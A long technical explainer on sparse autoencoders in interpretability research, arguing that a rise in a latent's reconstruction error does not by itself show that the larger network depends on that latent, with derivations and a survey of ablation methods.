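# Does a rise in reconstruction error show that a sparse autoencoder feature is causally important?

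## Sparse autoencoders and the perturbation test

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, which researchers hope people can interpret. Each direction corresponds to a unit called a latent. Someone who wants to monitor or steer the larger network through a latent needs to know whether that network depends on it. One test that takes little compute is to remove or disturb the latent and measure how much the autoencoder's reconstruction error rises. A large rise suggests that the latent matters for reconstructing the activation, but it doesn't show that the larger network depends on the latent.

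### Why single neurons are hard to read

When a language model processes text, each layer represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of numbers called the activation, $x$. Interpreting this vector one number at a time works badly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) gives the usual explanation. Networks seem to represent features, such as a topic or a grammatical role, as directions in activation space rather than as single neurons. When features rarely occur together, a network can also represent more of them than it has dimensions by giving them directions almost at right angles to one another. This arrangement, called superposition, causes a little interference between features. Bal trained a toy network to represent 32 features in 8 dimensions,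 with each feature absent from about 95% of inputs. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22, nearly three per dimension. Superposition matters for any test that disturbs a direction because a push along one feature's direction is also a small push along others, as the forum post *Finding features in transformers* explains.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

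A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo this packing. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation into a much longer vector $z$, with one entry for each latent:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

The ReLU step replaces every negative entry with zero. What remains, $z_i$, is the value of latent $i$, and it tells how strongly that latent is active on this input. A decoder then builds the reconstruction:

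$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, usually a vector of length 1. The residual, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ that the sum does not capture. The autoencoders in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) have 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and the largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained, on GPT-4, has 16 million latents.

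With that many directions to choose from, a good copy of $x$ is easy to make and need not mean anything. The training loss therefore charges for activity as well as for error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the values of all the latents, so training pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. The penalty is also known to shrink the values of latents that should be active. When Bal fixed which latents were active in one such autoencoder and re-optimised only their values, the values rose by 22.5% on average and the squared error improved by 91%.

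Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty with a TopK step, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. Their loss is the reconstruction error plus a term to revive "dead" latents, which have stopped activating altogether. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents ended up dead. Both designs train the autoencoder to copy the activation accurately, but neither loss includes a term for how the larger network then uses that activation.

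### Variance explained and splicing

Researchers grade a finished autoencoder in two ways. One is variance explained, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a set of autoencoders for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, defines it as

$$1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x \rVert_2^2}$$

so that a perfect copy scores 1. Definitions vary a little. Gao and colleagues divide the error by the error of always guessing the mean activation, which gives a different figure when that mean is far from zero. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a similar release for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained.

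The other way is to splice $\hat{x}$ into the larger network in place of $x$, run the rest of the network, and measure how much worse its predictions get. *Llama Scope* and *Gemma Scope* both report the resulting rise in the language model's loss alongside the reconstruction measure. Gao and colleagues add the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution over next tokens is from the old one. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also compares the activations at all later layers with and without the splice, to see whether the computation still follows a similar path.

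Splicing scores depend on the baseline used. With the 16-million-latent autoencoder spliced in, GPT-4 kept 98.2% of its performance, measured against a baseline of setting the activation to zero. Gao and colleagues distrust that figure because the baseline performs very poorly. They prefer to compare the loss with that of models trained with less compute. By that measure, the loss was what would be expected from a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

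### The perturbation test

Variance explained and splicing, as described so far, grade the autoencoder as a whole. The perturbation test grades one latent:

1. Encode the activation $x$ to get the values $z$.
2. Decode $z$ and record the reconstruction error.
3. Change the value of latent $i$ by an amount $\Delta$ and leave the other latents alone.
4. Decode again and record the new error.
5. Subtract the old error from the new one.

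The difference is the error increase, $R_i$, normally averaged over many inputs. Step 3 leaves many details unspecified, and researchers have implemented it in several ways.

| Perturbation | New value of the latent | Change $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | $-z_i$ |
| Mean ablation | its average over a dataset, $\bar{z}_i$ | $\bar{z}_i - z_i$ |
| Resample ablation | its value on another input $x'$ | $z_i(x') - z_i$ |
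| Added noise | $z_i$ plus a random draw $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Scaling | $\alpha z_i$ | $(\alpha - 1) z_i$ |
| Clamping | a fixed number $c$ | $c - z_i$ |

The forum post *Excursions into sparse autoencoders* gives an example of resampling, where the most active latent on one sentence is set to its value on a contrasting sentence. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) multiplies a latent by a scaling factor. A factor of 0 removes the latent, a factor between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a factor above 1 amplifies it.

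These choices can give different results, because zero ablation does nothing to a latent that is already at zero, whereas clamping can switch it on. In Bal's toy network, two of the 22 represented features each had a latent that pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction. Neither latent fired when its feature was present, so zeroing it had no effect, and a researcher who tried only ablation would have dismissed it. But when Bal clamped one of these latents to a negative value, the network's output for the matching feature rose, changing 310 times as much as the output for the average other feature.

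### Where to read the damage

Step 4 also involves choosing where to measure the damage, and most of what follows depends on that choice. After changing the latent, a researcher can compare the new reconstruction with the original activation to measure the error increase. Alternatively, the researcher can insert the altered reconstruction into the larger network, let it run on, and measure the change in the network's output, called the output effect.

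The error increase can be computed from only the activation and the autoencoder, without running any later layer of the network. Two networks with identical activations at this layer but different later layers would therefore give the same error increase for every latent, but the output effect could differ between them by any amount.

A plain splice discards the residual, so part of the measured output effect comes from the autoencoder's general imperfection rather than from the latent. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders* solves this by adding only the change in the reconstruction to the original activation. For a single latent, this shifts the activation by $(\alpha - 1) z_i d_i$ and changes nothing else. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) also keeps the residual in its ablations. It encodes the activation, zeroes the chosen latents, decodes, and adds the original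 residual back before patching the result into the model.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives a language-model example in which a large change to the activation had little effect on behaviour. A discovery method had ranked latents by their apparent relevance to a task. Zeroing the first-ranked latent barely changed the probability of the word in question. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent changed it visibly, although the edit to the activation was only a quarter as large.

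### From reconstruction gain to causal evidence

The measure predates its use on language models. In *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders*, Asperti (2018) defined a latent's "reconstruction gain" as the reconstruction error with the latent zeroed minus the error with it intact. A variational autoencoder compresses data such as images into a few noisy latents and rebuilds the data from them. Its loss includes a KL penalty that pulls each latent towards pure noise. In a network with 16 latents, trained on handwritten digits, Asperti found that only eight were in use. Zeroing the other eight made no visible difference to the digits the network generated.

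Asperti used the gain, a latent's contribution to reconstruction, to explain why latents become inactive. He added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to one active latent, retrained the network for one epoch after each increase, and compared the gain with the latent's KL penalty. Once the gain fell below the penalty, the network stopped using the latent and the gain collapsed. After he removed the noise, the network eventually started using the latent again.

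The gain is a sound measure for this purpose because Asperti was studying the autoencoder itself, so the reconstruction was the output of the network in question. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is a second network that researchers attach to the one they want to understand, so damage to its reconstruction has to be measured separately from damage to the original network's output.

*A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) explicitly treats distortion in the reconstruction as evidence that a latent is causally important. It first estimated how strongly each latent of an image autoencoder influenced the label that a separate classifier assigned. To validate these estimates, it zeroed the high-scoring latents and found that the reconstructed image became distorted. The distortion shows that the decoder needs those latents to reconstruct the image, but it doesn't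 show that they influence the label, because the classifier might ignore the part of the image that changed.

*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2025) defines a metric called "Causal Effect Strength", the average squared change in the decoder's output when one latent is set to a fixed value. Roy, Misra and colleagues swept each latent from −3 to +3 and computed the metric for six kinds of variational autoencoder on five image datasets. The metric is closely related to the increase in reconstruction error, but it compares the new output with the old output rather than with the input. A perturbation that improved the reconstruction could therefore still score as a strong effect.

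The score also tracks how well the autoencoder works overall. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) found a correlation of −0.886 between Causal Effect Strength and reconstruction error, so models with poor reconstructions also tended to have latents that scored as weak. The paper attributes this to strong KL penalties, which leave the latents little capacity and so worsen both measures. Reconstruction error doesn't fully explain the score, since three models with nearly equal error had scores between 0.157 and 0.183. The paper recommends always reporting reconstruction error alongside the causal score.

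Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest case among studies of sparse autoencoders, in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 latents on Dora-VAE, a network that compresses 3D shapes and rebuilds them. For each of 53,000 objects, they picked 16 latents and removed each one in steps of 5%, for 848,000 ablations in all. They defined the "impact" of an ablation as the rise in mean squared error from no removal to full removal. Impact was higher for latents that were active more often and more strongly. The error typically rose along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then with a sudden jump. In one example, removing a latent made parts of a shape vanish from one region and reappear in another, and Miao and colleagues took this as a sign of a causal relationship between the latent and position.

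That reading is reasonable only because they measured Dora-VAE's own reconstruction error, at the end of its decoder. They also subtracted the latent's contribution directly from the activation, so the sparse autoencoder's residual stayed in place. In the terms used above, their "impact" is an output effect, and the network's output happens to be a reconstruction. The result does not support inferring causation from the sparse autoencoder's own error.

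Explicit claims that a rise in reconstruction error shows a feature is causally important are hard to find. The inference is usually left unstated, and it seems natural because of how sparse autoencoders are evaluated. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a fundamental premise of the field is that strong reconstruction indicates a meaningful decomposition of the activations. Someone who accepts that premise could easily conclude that the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction are the ones the network uses. But the same paper gives a reason to doubt the premise. Some autoencoders with parts frozen during training matched the reconstruction quality of fully trained ones, and their latents were nearly as interpretable.

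Ranking latents by how strongly they activate is another form of the same shortcut, since a strongly active latent usually adds a lot to the reconstruction. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) compared this ranking with one that also uses gradients from the model's output. On average, only 18% of the latents in the top half by activation were also in the top half of the second ranking.

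## What it means for a latent to be causally important

"Causally important" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as saying more than the methods had shown.

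### Five claims about a latent

Let $g$ stand for the network's later layers, so that $g(x)$ is the output that they compute from the activation $x$. A researcher who calls latent $i$ causally important could be making any of these claims:

| Claim | What has to be true | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | $R_i = \lVert e - \Delta d_i \rVert_2^2 - \lVert e \rVert_2^2 > 0$ | Change the latent, decode, and compare with the activation |
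| Output effect | $g(x + \Delta d_i) \neq g(x)$ for some input and some $\Delta$ | Change the latent, keep the residual, and run the later layers |
| Functional importance | The latent matters for explaining the network's behaviour on its training distribution | Resample the latent's value on many ordinary inputs and average the output effect |
| Necessity or sufficiency | A named behaviour disappears without the latent, or appears because of it | Swap the latent's value between prompts that produce the behaviour and prompts that don't |
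| Variable | The latent plays the part of a variable in an algorithm that the network carries out | Swap the latent's value between inputs and compare the output with the algorithm's prediction |

The output claim, unlike the reconstruction claim, is about the network, but it is weak because one input is enough to establish it and a large enough push along almost any direction will change the output a little. The size of the effect and how it compares with a baseline therefore matter more than whether there is an effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the effect of removing a chosen set of latents with that of removing a random set of equal size.

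Functional importance is a term from *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. A feature has it if it is important for explaining the network's behaviour on the training distribution. The paper gives this definition in words, but one natural way to put a number on it is

$$I_i = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( g(x) \,\Vert\, g(x + (z_i(x') - z_i(x))\, d_i) \big) \right]$$

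where $x$ and $x'$ come from two random inputs in the training distribution. Because $I_i$ is an average, a latent that fires once in a million tokens can score close to zero even if it changes the output completely whenever it fires. The paper also warns that a feature's effect on squared error may not correlate strongly with its functional importance. An autoencoder that minimises squared error may therefore spend much of its limited capacity on features that hardly matter to the network.

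According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a component is necessary for a specific behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) test both with pairs of prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To test whether a latent is necessary, we can run the Colosseum prompt with the latent's value from the Louvre prompt and check whether the network still answers "Rome". To test whether it is sufficient, we can run the Louvre prompt with the latent's value from the Colosseum prompt and check whether the network answers "Rome".

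A latent can pass one of these tests and fail the other. It is necessary but not sufficient if the behaviour also requires a second latent, and sufficient but not necessary if a second latent could produce the behaviour on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the results hold only for the kind of prompts used in the experiment.

A group of latents can also be necessary even if no single latent in it is. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, zeroing nine selected latents cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Zeroing random groups of nine, matched for how often and how strongly they fire, left accuracy at 93.6% on average. This is good evidence that the task depends on something in the selected group, but it doesn't show that any particular latent is necessary. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removed latents from an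 image classifier one at a time. Removing a latent could slightly lower the evidence for the correct class, but it never changed the predicted class, so those latents affected the output without being necessary for the classification.

Joshi and colleagues use a stricter standard for necessity. They treat it as a claim that, for one specific input, the output would have been different without the component, and they argue that an average over prompts can't establish this. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, is more optimistic about such counterfactuals because researchers control a neural network's whole computation. The two positions are compatible. Rerunning one prompt without the latent answers the question for that prompt, but the answer depends on what replaces the latent's value and what the researcher holds fixed.

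The variable claim is the most demanding. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) states it in terms of causal abstraction, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a general theory of that idea. A researcher proposes an algorithm and matches its variables to parts of the network. The match is exact if intervening on the network always has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

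A network should complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". One possible algorithm finds the repeated name and answers with the other one. Under the hypothesis that a latent holds the repeated name, replacing its value with the value from a sentence that repeats "Mary" should change the network's answer to "John". *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) scores such hypotheses by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

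*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applies this test in a benchmark of four tasks, one of which is completing sentences like the one above. Latents from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons at isolating the variables of a proposed algorithm. A method that uses the algorithm to learn its directions did best. Treating a latent as a variable of the network therefore requires specific evidence.

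### From error increase to importance, premise by premise

Written out in full, the inference from error increase to causal importance has five steps:

1. Perturbing the latent raises the reconstruction error.
2. A higher error means that information about the activation is gone.
3. The network uses that information.
4. So the latent affects the network's behaviour.
5. So the latent is a real variable of the network.

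The perturbation test establishes only that the error rises. Everything after that needs an assumption or a further experiment.

Squared error measures the distance between an activation and its reconstruction, which can grow without any loss of information. For example, doubling a latent's value raises the error of a good reconstruction, but halving the new value restores the original. Setting the value to a constant does erase the information it carried, unless other latents carry the same information. Many language models also rescale the activation before passing it to a layer, so a reconstruction whose norm is much too small can have a large error and still be usable. Some of the autoencoders in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* produced reconstructions of this kind.

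The reconstruction-error test provides no data on whether the network uses the information in a latent. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. They put the training of a sparse autoencoder at the level of association because it shows only that a sparse set of directions reconstructs the activations well. Perturbing a latent in this test doesn't raise the evidence to the level of intervention, because it changes only the autoencoder's output and the network's later layers never receive the altered vector. Showing that the activation contains the information isn't enough either. As Joshi and colleagues note, a simple classifier can often read a concept from an activation even though the network's own computation doesn't depend on it.

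Even if a later layer responds to the latent, the network's behaviour may not change. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he didn't survive because of the boulder. Similarly, a latent may strongly affect a neuron that strongly affects the output, while also triggering something else that cancels the effect. Mueller expects the first step in such a chain to reliably affect the last only when all the relevant information passes through the intermediate step. That could be true of a whole activation vector, but there is no reason to expect it of a single latent.

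The last step, from showing that a latent affects behaviour to claiming that it is a variable, needs assumptions about the autoencoder. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list four: the autoencoder has found the network's own directions rather than an arbitrary alternative; no latent splits into simpler ones; each latent stands for one concept; and together the latents cover everything causally relevant. None of the ten papers they audited had a section stating its assumptions. An experiment they cite is evidence against the first assumption, because about a third of the latents in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

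A low reconstruction error can't show which set of latents is right. Joshi and colleagues point out that if the encoder mixes the latents in any reversible way and the decoder undoes the mixing, the error stays the same. The sparsity penalty rules out many of these alternatives, but it doesn't guarantee that only one remains.

### Three imagined cases

Simple examples show how much the error increase can differ from the effect on the output. Suppose that an autoencoder reconstructs every activation perfectly and that the later layers don't rescale the activation. Because the residual is then zero, changing a latent by $\Delta$ raises the error by exactly $\Delta^2$.

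If a latent's value varies with a standard deviation of 10 but the later layers give its direction a weight of zero, replacing the value with its mean raises the reconstruction error by 100 on average and leaves the output unchanged. Real networks can come close to this. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that resampling the direction of greatest variance at one layer of GPT-2 small, at every token except the first, changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01.

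**A small direction that later layers amplify.** This latent's standard deviation is 0.1, so the same ablation raises the error by only 0.01. The later layers multiply the latent's value by 50 and add the result to one token's logit, the raw score used to compute its probability. A change of one standard deviation therefore shifts the logit by 5, which multiplies or divides the token's odds by about 150. Ranking by error increase would still place the unread latent higher, because ablating it raises the error 10,000 times as much.

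An autoencoder might not even learn a latent for such a small direction, and a perturbation test can't find a concept that has no latent. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found that when two concepts both mattered for a task, their autoencoders tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight, a problem they call feature occlusion.

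Two latents can carry the same information. For example, both might equal 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, with decoder directions at right angles. If the later layers produce some behaviour when either latent is active, then zeroing one latent while the feature is present raises the error by 1 and leaves the behaviour intact. Zeroing both raises the error by 2 and removes the behaviour.

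Here the error increase correctly identifies both latents as important, whereas a researcher who ablated one at a time and looked only at the output would dismiss both. But the error increase is right only by luck, because it would be the same if the later layers required both latents or ignored them. A sufficiency test is more informative, because switching on either latent when the feature is absent makes the behaviour appear. Mueller recommends both removing active components and activating inactive ones. As of 2024, he knew of no confirmed case in a large language model of components that were redundant in this strict sense, although researchers had found backup components that take over after an ablation.

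### Replacing the later layers

The increase in reconstruction error depends only on the activation and the autoencoder, so it would stay the same if someone replaced every layer of the trained network after that activation.

The latents' effects on the output, however, depend on the new layers. No latent has any effect if these layers give the same output for every activation. Latent $i$ can have an arbitrarily large effect if they use only the activation's component along $d_i$ and multiply it by a large number. So no formula can convert an increase in reconstruction error into an output effect without some information about the later layers.

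Recording the network's outputs as well as its activations isn't always enough to fix this. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves a related result in which the outputs on all the observed inputs stay the same too. Treat the output as a single number, such as the log-probability of an answer. Choose a vector $\zeta$ at right angles to every difference between the observed activations, and define

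$$g_\zeta(x) = g(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_1)$$

where $x_1$ is one of those activations. The extra term is zero on every observed activation, so $g$ and $g_\zeta$ look identical. But if an intervention shifts the activation by $u$, the two predictions for its effect differ by $\zeta^\top u$. Whenever $u$ points even partly outside the directions in which the observed activations vary, a suitable choice of $\zeta$ can make this difference any size, positive or negative.

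This result is weaker when the data are more varied. The paper evaluated prompts in groups of at most eleven, so almost all of a typical intervention lay outside the directions that a group covered. If the observed activations varied in every direction, no such $\zeta$ would exist. A researcher with access to the network's weights can also avoid the problem by computing gradients through the later layers.

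The thought experiment replaces the later layers, but in a real network, training adjusts the earlier and later layers together. The directions with the most variance may therefore tend to be the ones that later layers use. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and the thought experiment doesn't refute it. It does show that an error increase can't establish an effect on the output by itself. Any link between the two would be a regularity of trained networks, and researchers would have to measure its strength.

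## What the rise in reconstruction error measures

For an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the increase in error can be calculated exactly from how much the latent's value changes, the length of its decoder direction, and how far the residual already points along that direction.

### Deriving the formula

The decoder is linear, so changing latent $i$ by $\Delta$ while the other latents keep their values changes the reconstruction from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + \Delta d_i$. The residual therefore changes from $e$ to $e - \Delta d_i$. Its new squared length is

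$$\lVert e - \Delta d_i \rVert_2^2 = \lVert e \rVert_2^2 - 2\Delta\,(e \cdot d_i) + \Delta^2 \lVert d_i \rVert_2^2$$

and subtracting the original error leaves

$$R_i = \Delta^2 \lVert d_i \rVert_2^2 - 2\Delta\,(e \cdot d_i)$$

Zero ablation lowers the latent by its whole value, so $\Delta = -z_i$. With a decoder direction of length 1, the formula becomes

$$R_i = z_i^2 + 2 z_i\,(e \cdot d_i)$$

The term $z_i^2$ is the squared size of the edit. The residual term, $2 z_i (e \cdot d_i)$, depends on whether the reconstruction already fell short or overshot along $d_i$. Suppose $z_i = 3$. If the reconstruction falls short by 0.5 along $d_i$, ablation raises the shortfall to 3.5, and the squared error rises by 12 rather than the 9 given by $z_i^2$ alone. If the reconstruction overshoots by 0.5, ablation leaves a shortfall of 2.5, and the squared error rises by 6.

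Decoder directions conventionally have length 1 because of the sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that without this constraint, training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking the latents' values and lengthening their directions, without changing the reconstruction.

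### The residual term at the optimum

Suppose the active latents' values are a least-squares fit, meaning that they minimise the squared error on this input. The derivative of the error with respect to $z_i$, which is $-2(e \cdot d_i)$, must then be zero. The residual term is therefore zero, and $R_i = z_i^2$. This holds even if the active directions overlap, although removing two overlapping latents together adds a further term.

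With a sparsity penalty, the quantity to minimise is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' values. Setting its derivative to zero for an active latent gives

$$-2(e \cdot d_i) + \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e \cdot d_i = \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

and therefore

$$R_i = z_i^2 + \lambda z_i$$

The same condition appears in the lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) puts a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, so its $\lambda$ corresponds to $\lambda/2$ here.

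The extra $\lambda z_i$ comes from shrinkage. If the activation is $g$ times $d_i$, the penalty reduces the latent's value to $z_i = g - \lambda/2$, which leaves a residual of length $\lambda/2$. Ablating the latent raises the error from $\lambda^2/4$ to $g^2$. With $\lambda = 2$ and $g = 10$, the latent's value is 9, its square is 81, and the error rises by 99. With $g = 2$, the value and its square are both 1, and the error rises by 3. Shrinkage therefore makes the largest proportional difference for weak latents.

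The extra term can't change the ranking on a single input, because $z_i^2 + \lambda z_i$ always rises with $z_i$, but it can change the ranking of averages over many inputs. For example, a latent that always has the value 1 and a latent that has the value 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest both have a mean squared value of 1. With $\lambda = 2$, the average error increase is 3 for the constant latent and 1.2 for the other, because the constant latent has the higher mean.

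The size of $\lambda$ depends on how the training code defines the error. According to *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), Wright and Sharkey derived an optimal value of $g - cd/2$ for a penalty coefficient $c$ and an activation with $d$ dimensions. The factor of $d$ appears when the code averages the squared error over dimensions instead of summing it, which makes $\lambda = cd$. For a 768-dimensional activation, a coefficient of 0.001 then shrinks the value by 0.384.

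When active directions overlap, the amount of shrinkage changes too. *Perfect Recovery Conditions For Non-Negative Sparse Modeling* (2015) gives the solution for coefficients that can't be negative, as in a sparse autoencoder. In the notation used here, the active values are

$$z = z_{\mathrm{LS}} - \frac{\lambda}{2}(D^\top D)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

where $z_{\mathrm{LS}}$ is the least-squares fit and the columns of $D$ are the active directions. The overlaps affect each value through $D^\top D$, but $e \cdot d_i$ is still $\lambda/2$ for every active latent, so the formula for the error increase stays the same.

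*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states that, at the optimum, the residual's correlation with an inactive latent's direction can't exceed its correlation with the active latents' directions. Here that means $e \cdot d_j \leq \lambda/2$, so clamping an inactive latent to a positive value $c$ raises the error by at least $c^2 - \lambda c$. This can therefore improve the reconstruction only if $c$ is less than $\lambda$.

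### How closely trained autoencoders match the formula

The general formula is exact for any linear decoder. The shorter versions need optimal values, which a trained encoder only approximates because it computes every value in one pass through fixed weights instead of solving a new optimisation problem for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as trading accuracy for speed.

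Better training can't always close the gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves this for sparse signals compressed into fewer dimensions than there are sources, where at least two sources can be active together. An encoder with one linear layer followed by a nonlinearity can't recover all such signals, even when a better algorithm could. The linear layer's outputs span no more dimensions than the activation has, which is too few for the encoder to identify the right sources for every sparse combination.

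When Gao and colleagues fixed which latents were active and re-optimised their values, the reconstruction error fell noticeably for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders, so neither kind had started at a least-squares fit. The values tended to rise in the ReLU autoencoders, as shrinkage would predict, but not in the TopK ones. Bal found the same contrast in the toy network, where re-optimisation changed the TopK values by only −0.05% on average, compared with the 22.5% rise with a sparsity penalty.

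Averages over many inputs should match the formula better than individual inputs do. Multiplying one ReLU latent's encoder weights and bias by a common factor multiplies its value by that factor on every input. If training has reached a point where small changes to the encoder no longer reduce the average loss, this change can't reduce it either. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i (e \cdot d_i)] = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z_i]$$

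The average error increase is then $\mathbb{E}[z_i^2] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[z_i]$, the same as if the encoder had found the optimum on every input. The same argument gives $\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]$ for a TopK autoencoder, whose training gradient doesn't account for changes in which latents are in the top $k$. In practice, training only gets close to such a point, and the averages can shift on new data.

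Rajamanoharan and colleagues provide a way to check the total. Their relative reconstruction bias, $\gamma$, equals 1 if multiplying all the reconstructions by a common factor can't reduce the error, and is below 1 if they are too small. Ignoring the decoder's bias, their definition implies that

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}[2 z_i (e \cdot d_i)] = 2\left(\frac{1}{\gamma} - 1\right)\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

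If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the residual terms add up to about 22% of the reconstruction's mean squared length. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that $\gamma$ was below 1 for autoencoders with the usual penalty, and that stronger penalties increased the shrinkage. Their gated design applies the penalty only to the part of the encoder that decides which latents are active, and its $\gamma$ was close to 1. The residual terms of a gated autoencoder should therefore add up to roughly zero, although they may still be large for particular latents.

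### What each perturbation measures

The choice of perturbation determines which statistic of the latent's own values appears in each of these formulas, and none of them includes anything from a later layer.

Added noise gives the clearest example. Let $\varepsilon$ be random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, drawn independently of the activation. For a direction of length 1, the error increase is $\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon(e \cdot d_i)$. The last part averages to zero, which leaves

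$$\mathbb{E}[R_i] = \sigma^2$$

Every latent gets this score whatever it represents, even a dead one, and so would a random direction of length 1 that the autoencoder had never learned. Any ranking the test produces is therefore due to chance. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, a zero residual and 10,000 draws per latent, the scores would vary around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.014, and their order would reflect only sampling error.

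If the decoder directions have different lengths, the score becomes $\sigma^2 \lVert d_i \rVert_2^2$. This varies between latents but isn't more meaningful, because halving a latent's values and doubling the length of its direction quadruples its noise score without changing any reconstruction. The same rescaling doesn't change its score under zero ablation.

The table gives the expected increase for other perturbations, assuming directions of length 1 and a residual for which both $e \cdot d_i$ and $z_i(e \cdot d_i)$ average to zero. Here $\bar{z}_i$ is the latent's mean value and $p_i$ is its firing rate, the share of inputs on which it is active.

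| Perturbation | Expected error increase | What determines the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]$ | Mean squared activation |
| Mean ablation | $\mathrm{Var}(z_i)$ | Variance |
| Resample ablation | $2\,\mathrm{Var}(z_i)$ | Variance |
| Noise of fixed variance on every input | $\sigma^2$ | Chance |
| Noise of fixed variance only where the latent fires | $p_i \sigma^2$ | Firing rate |
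| Noise proportional to the value, with relative variance $s^2$ | $s^2\,\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]$ | Mean squared activation |
| Scaling by $\alpha$ | $(\alpha - 1)^2\,\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]$ | Mean squared activation |
| Clamping to $c$ | $(c - \bar{z}_i)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(z_i)$ | Variance and distance of the mean from $c$ |

The scores of the constant latent and the rare latent from the shrinkage example depend heavily on the choice of perturbation. Zero ablation gives both a score of 1. Mean ablation gives the rare latent 0.99 and the constant latent 0. Adding noise only where a latent fires reverses the order, giving the rare latent $0.01\sigma^2$ and the constant latent $\sigma^2$. All three results correctly describe how the latents fire, and a researcher could compute them from the latents' values without perturbing anything.

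Squaring also gives great weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the activation variance in the middle layers of the language models they studied. A latent can therefore get a high score just because it helps to reconstruct this direction.

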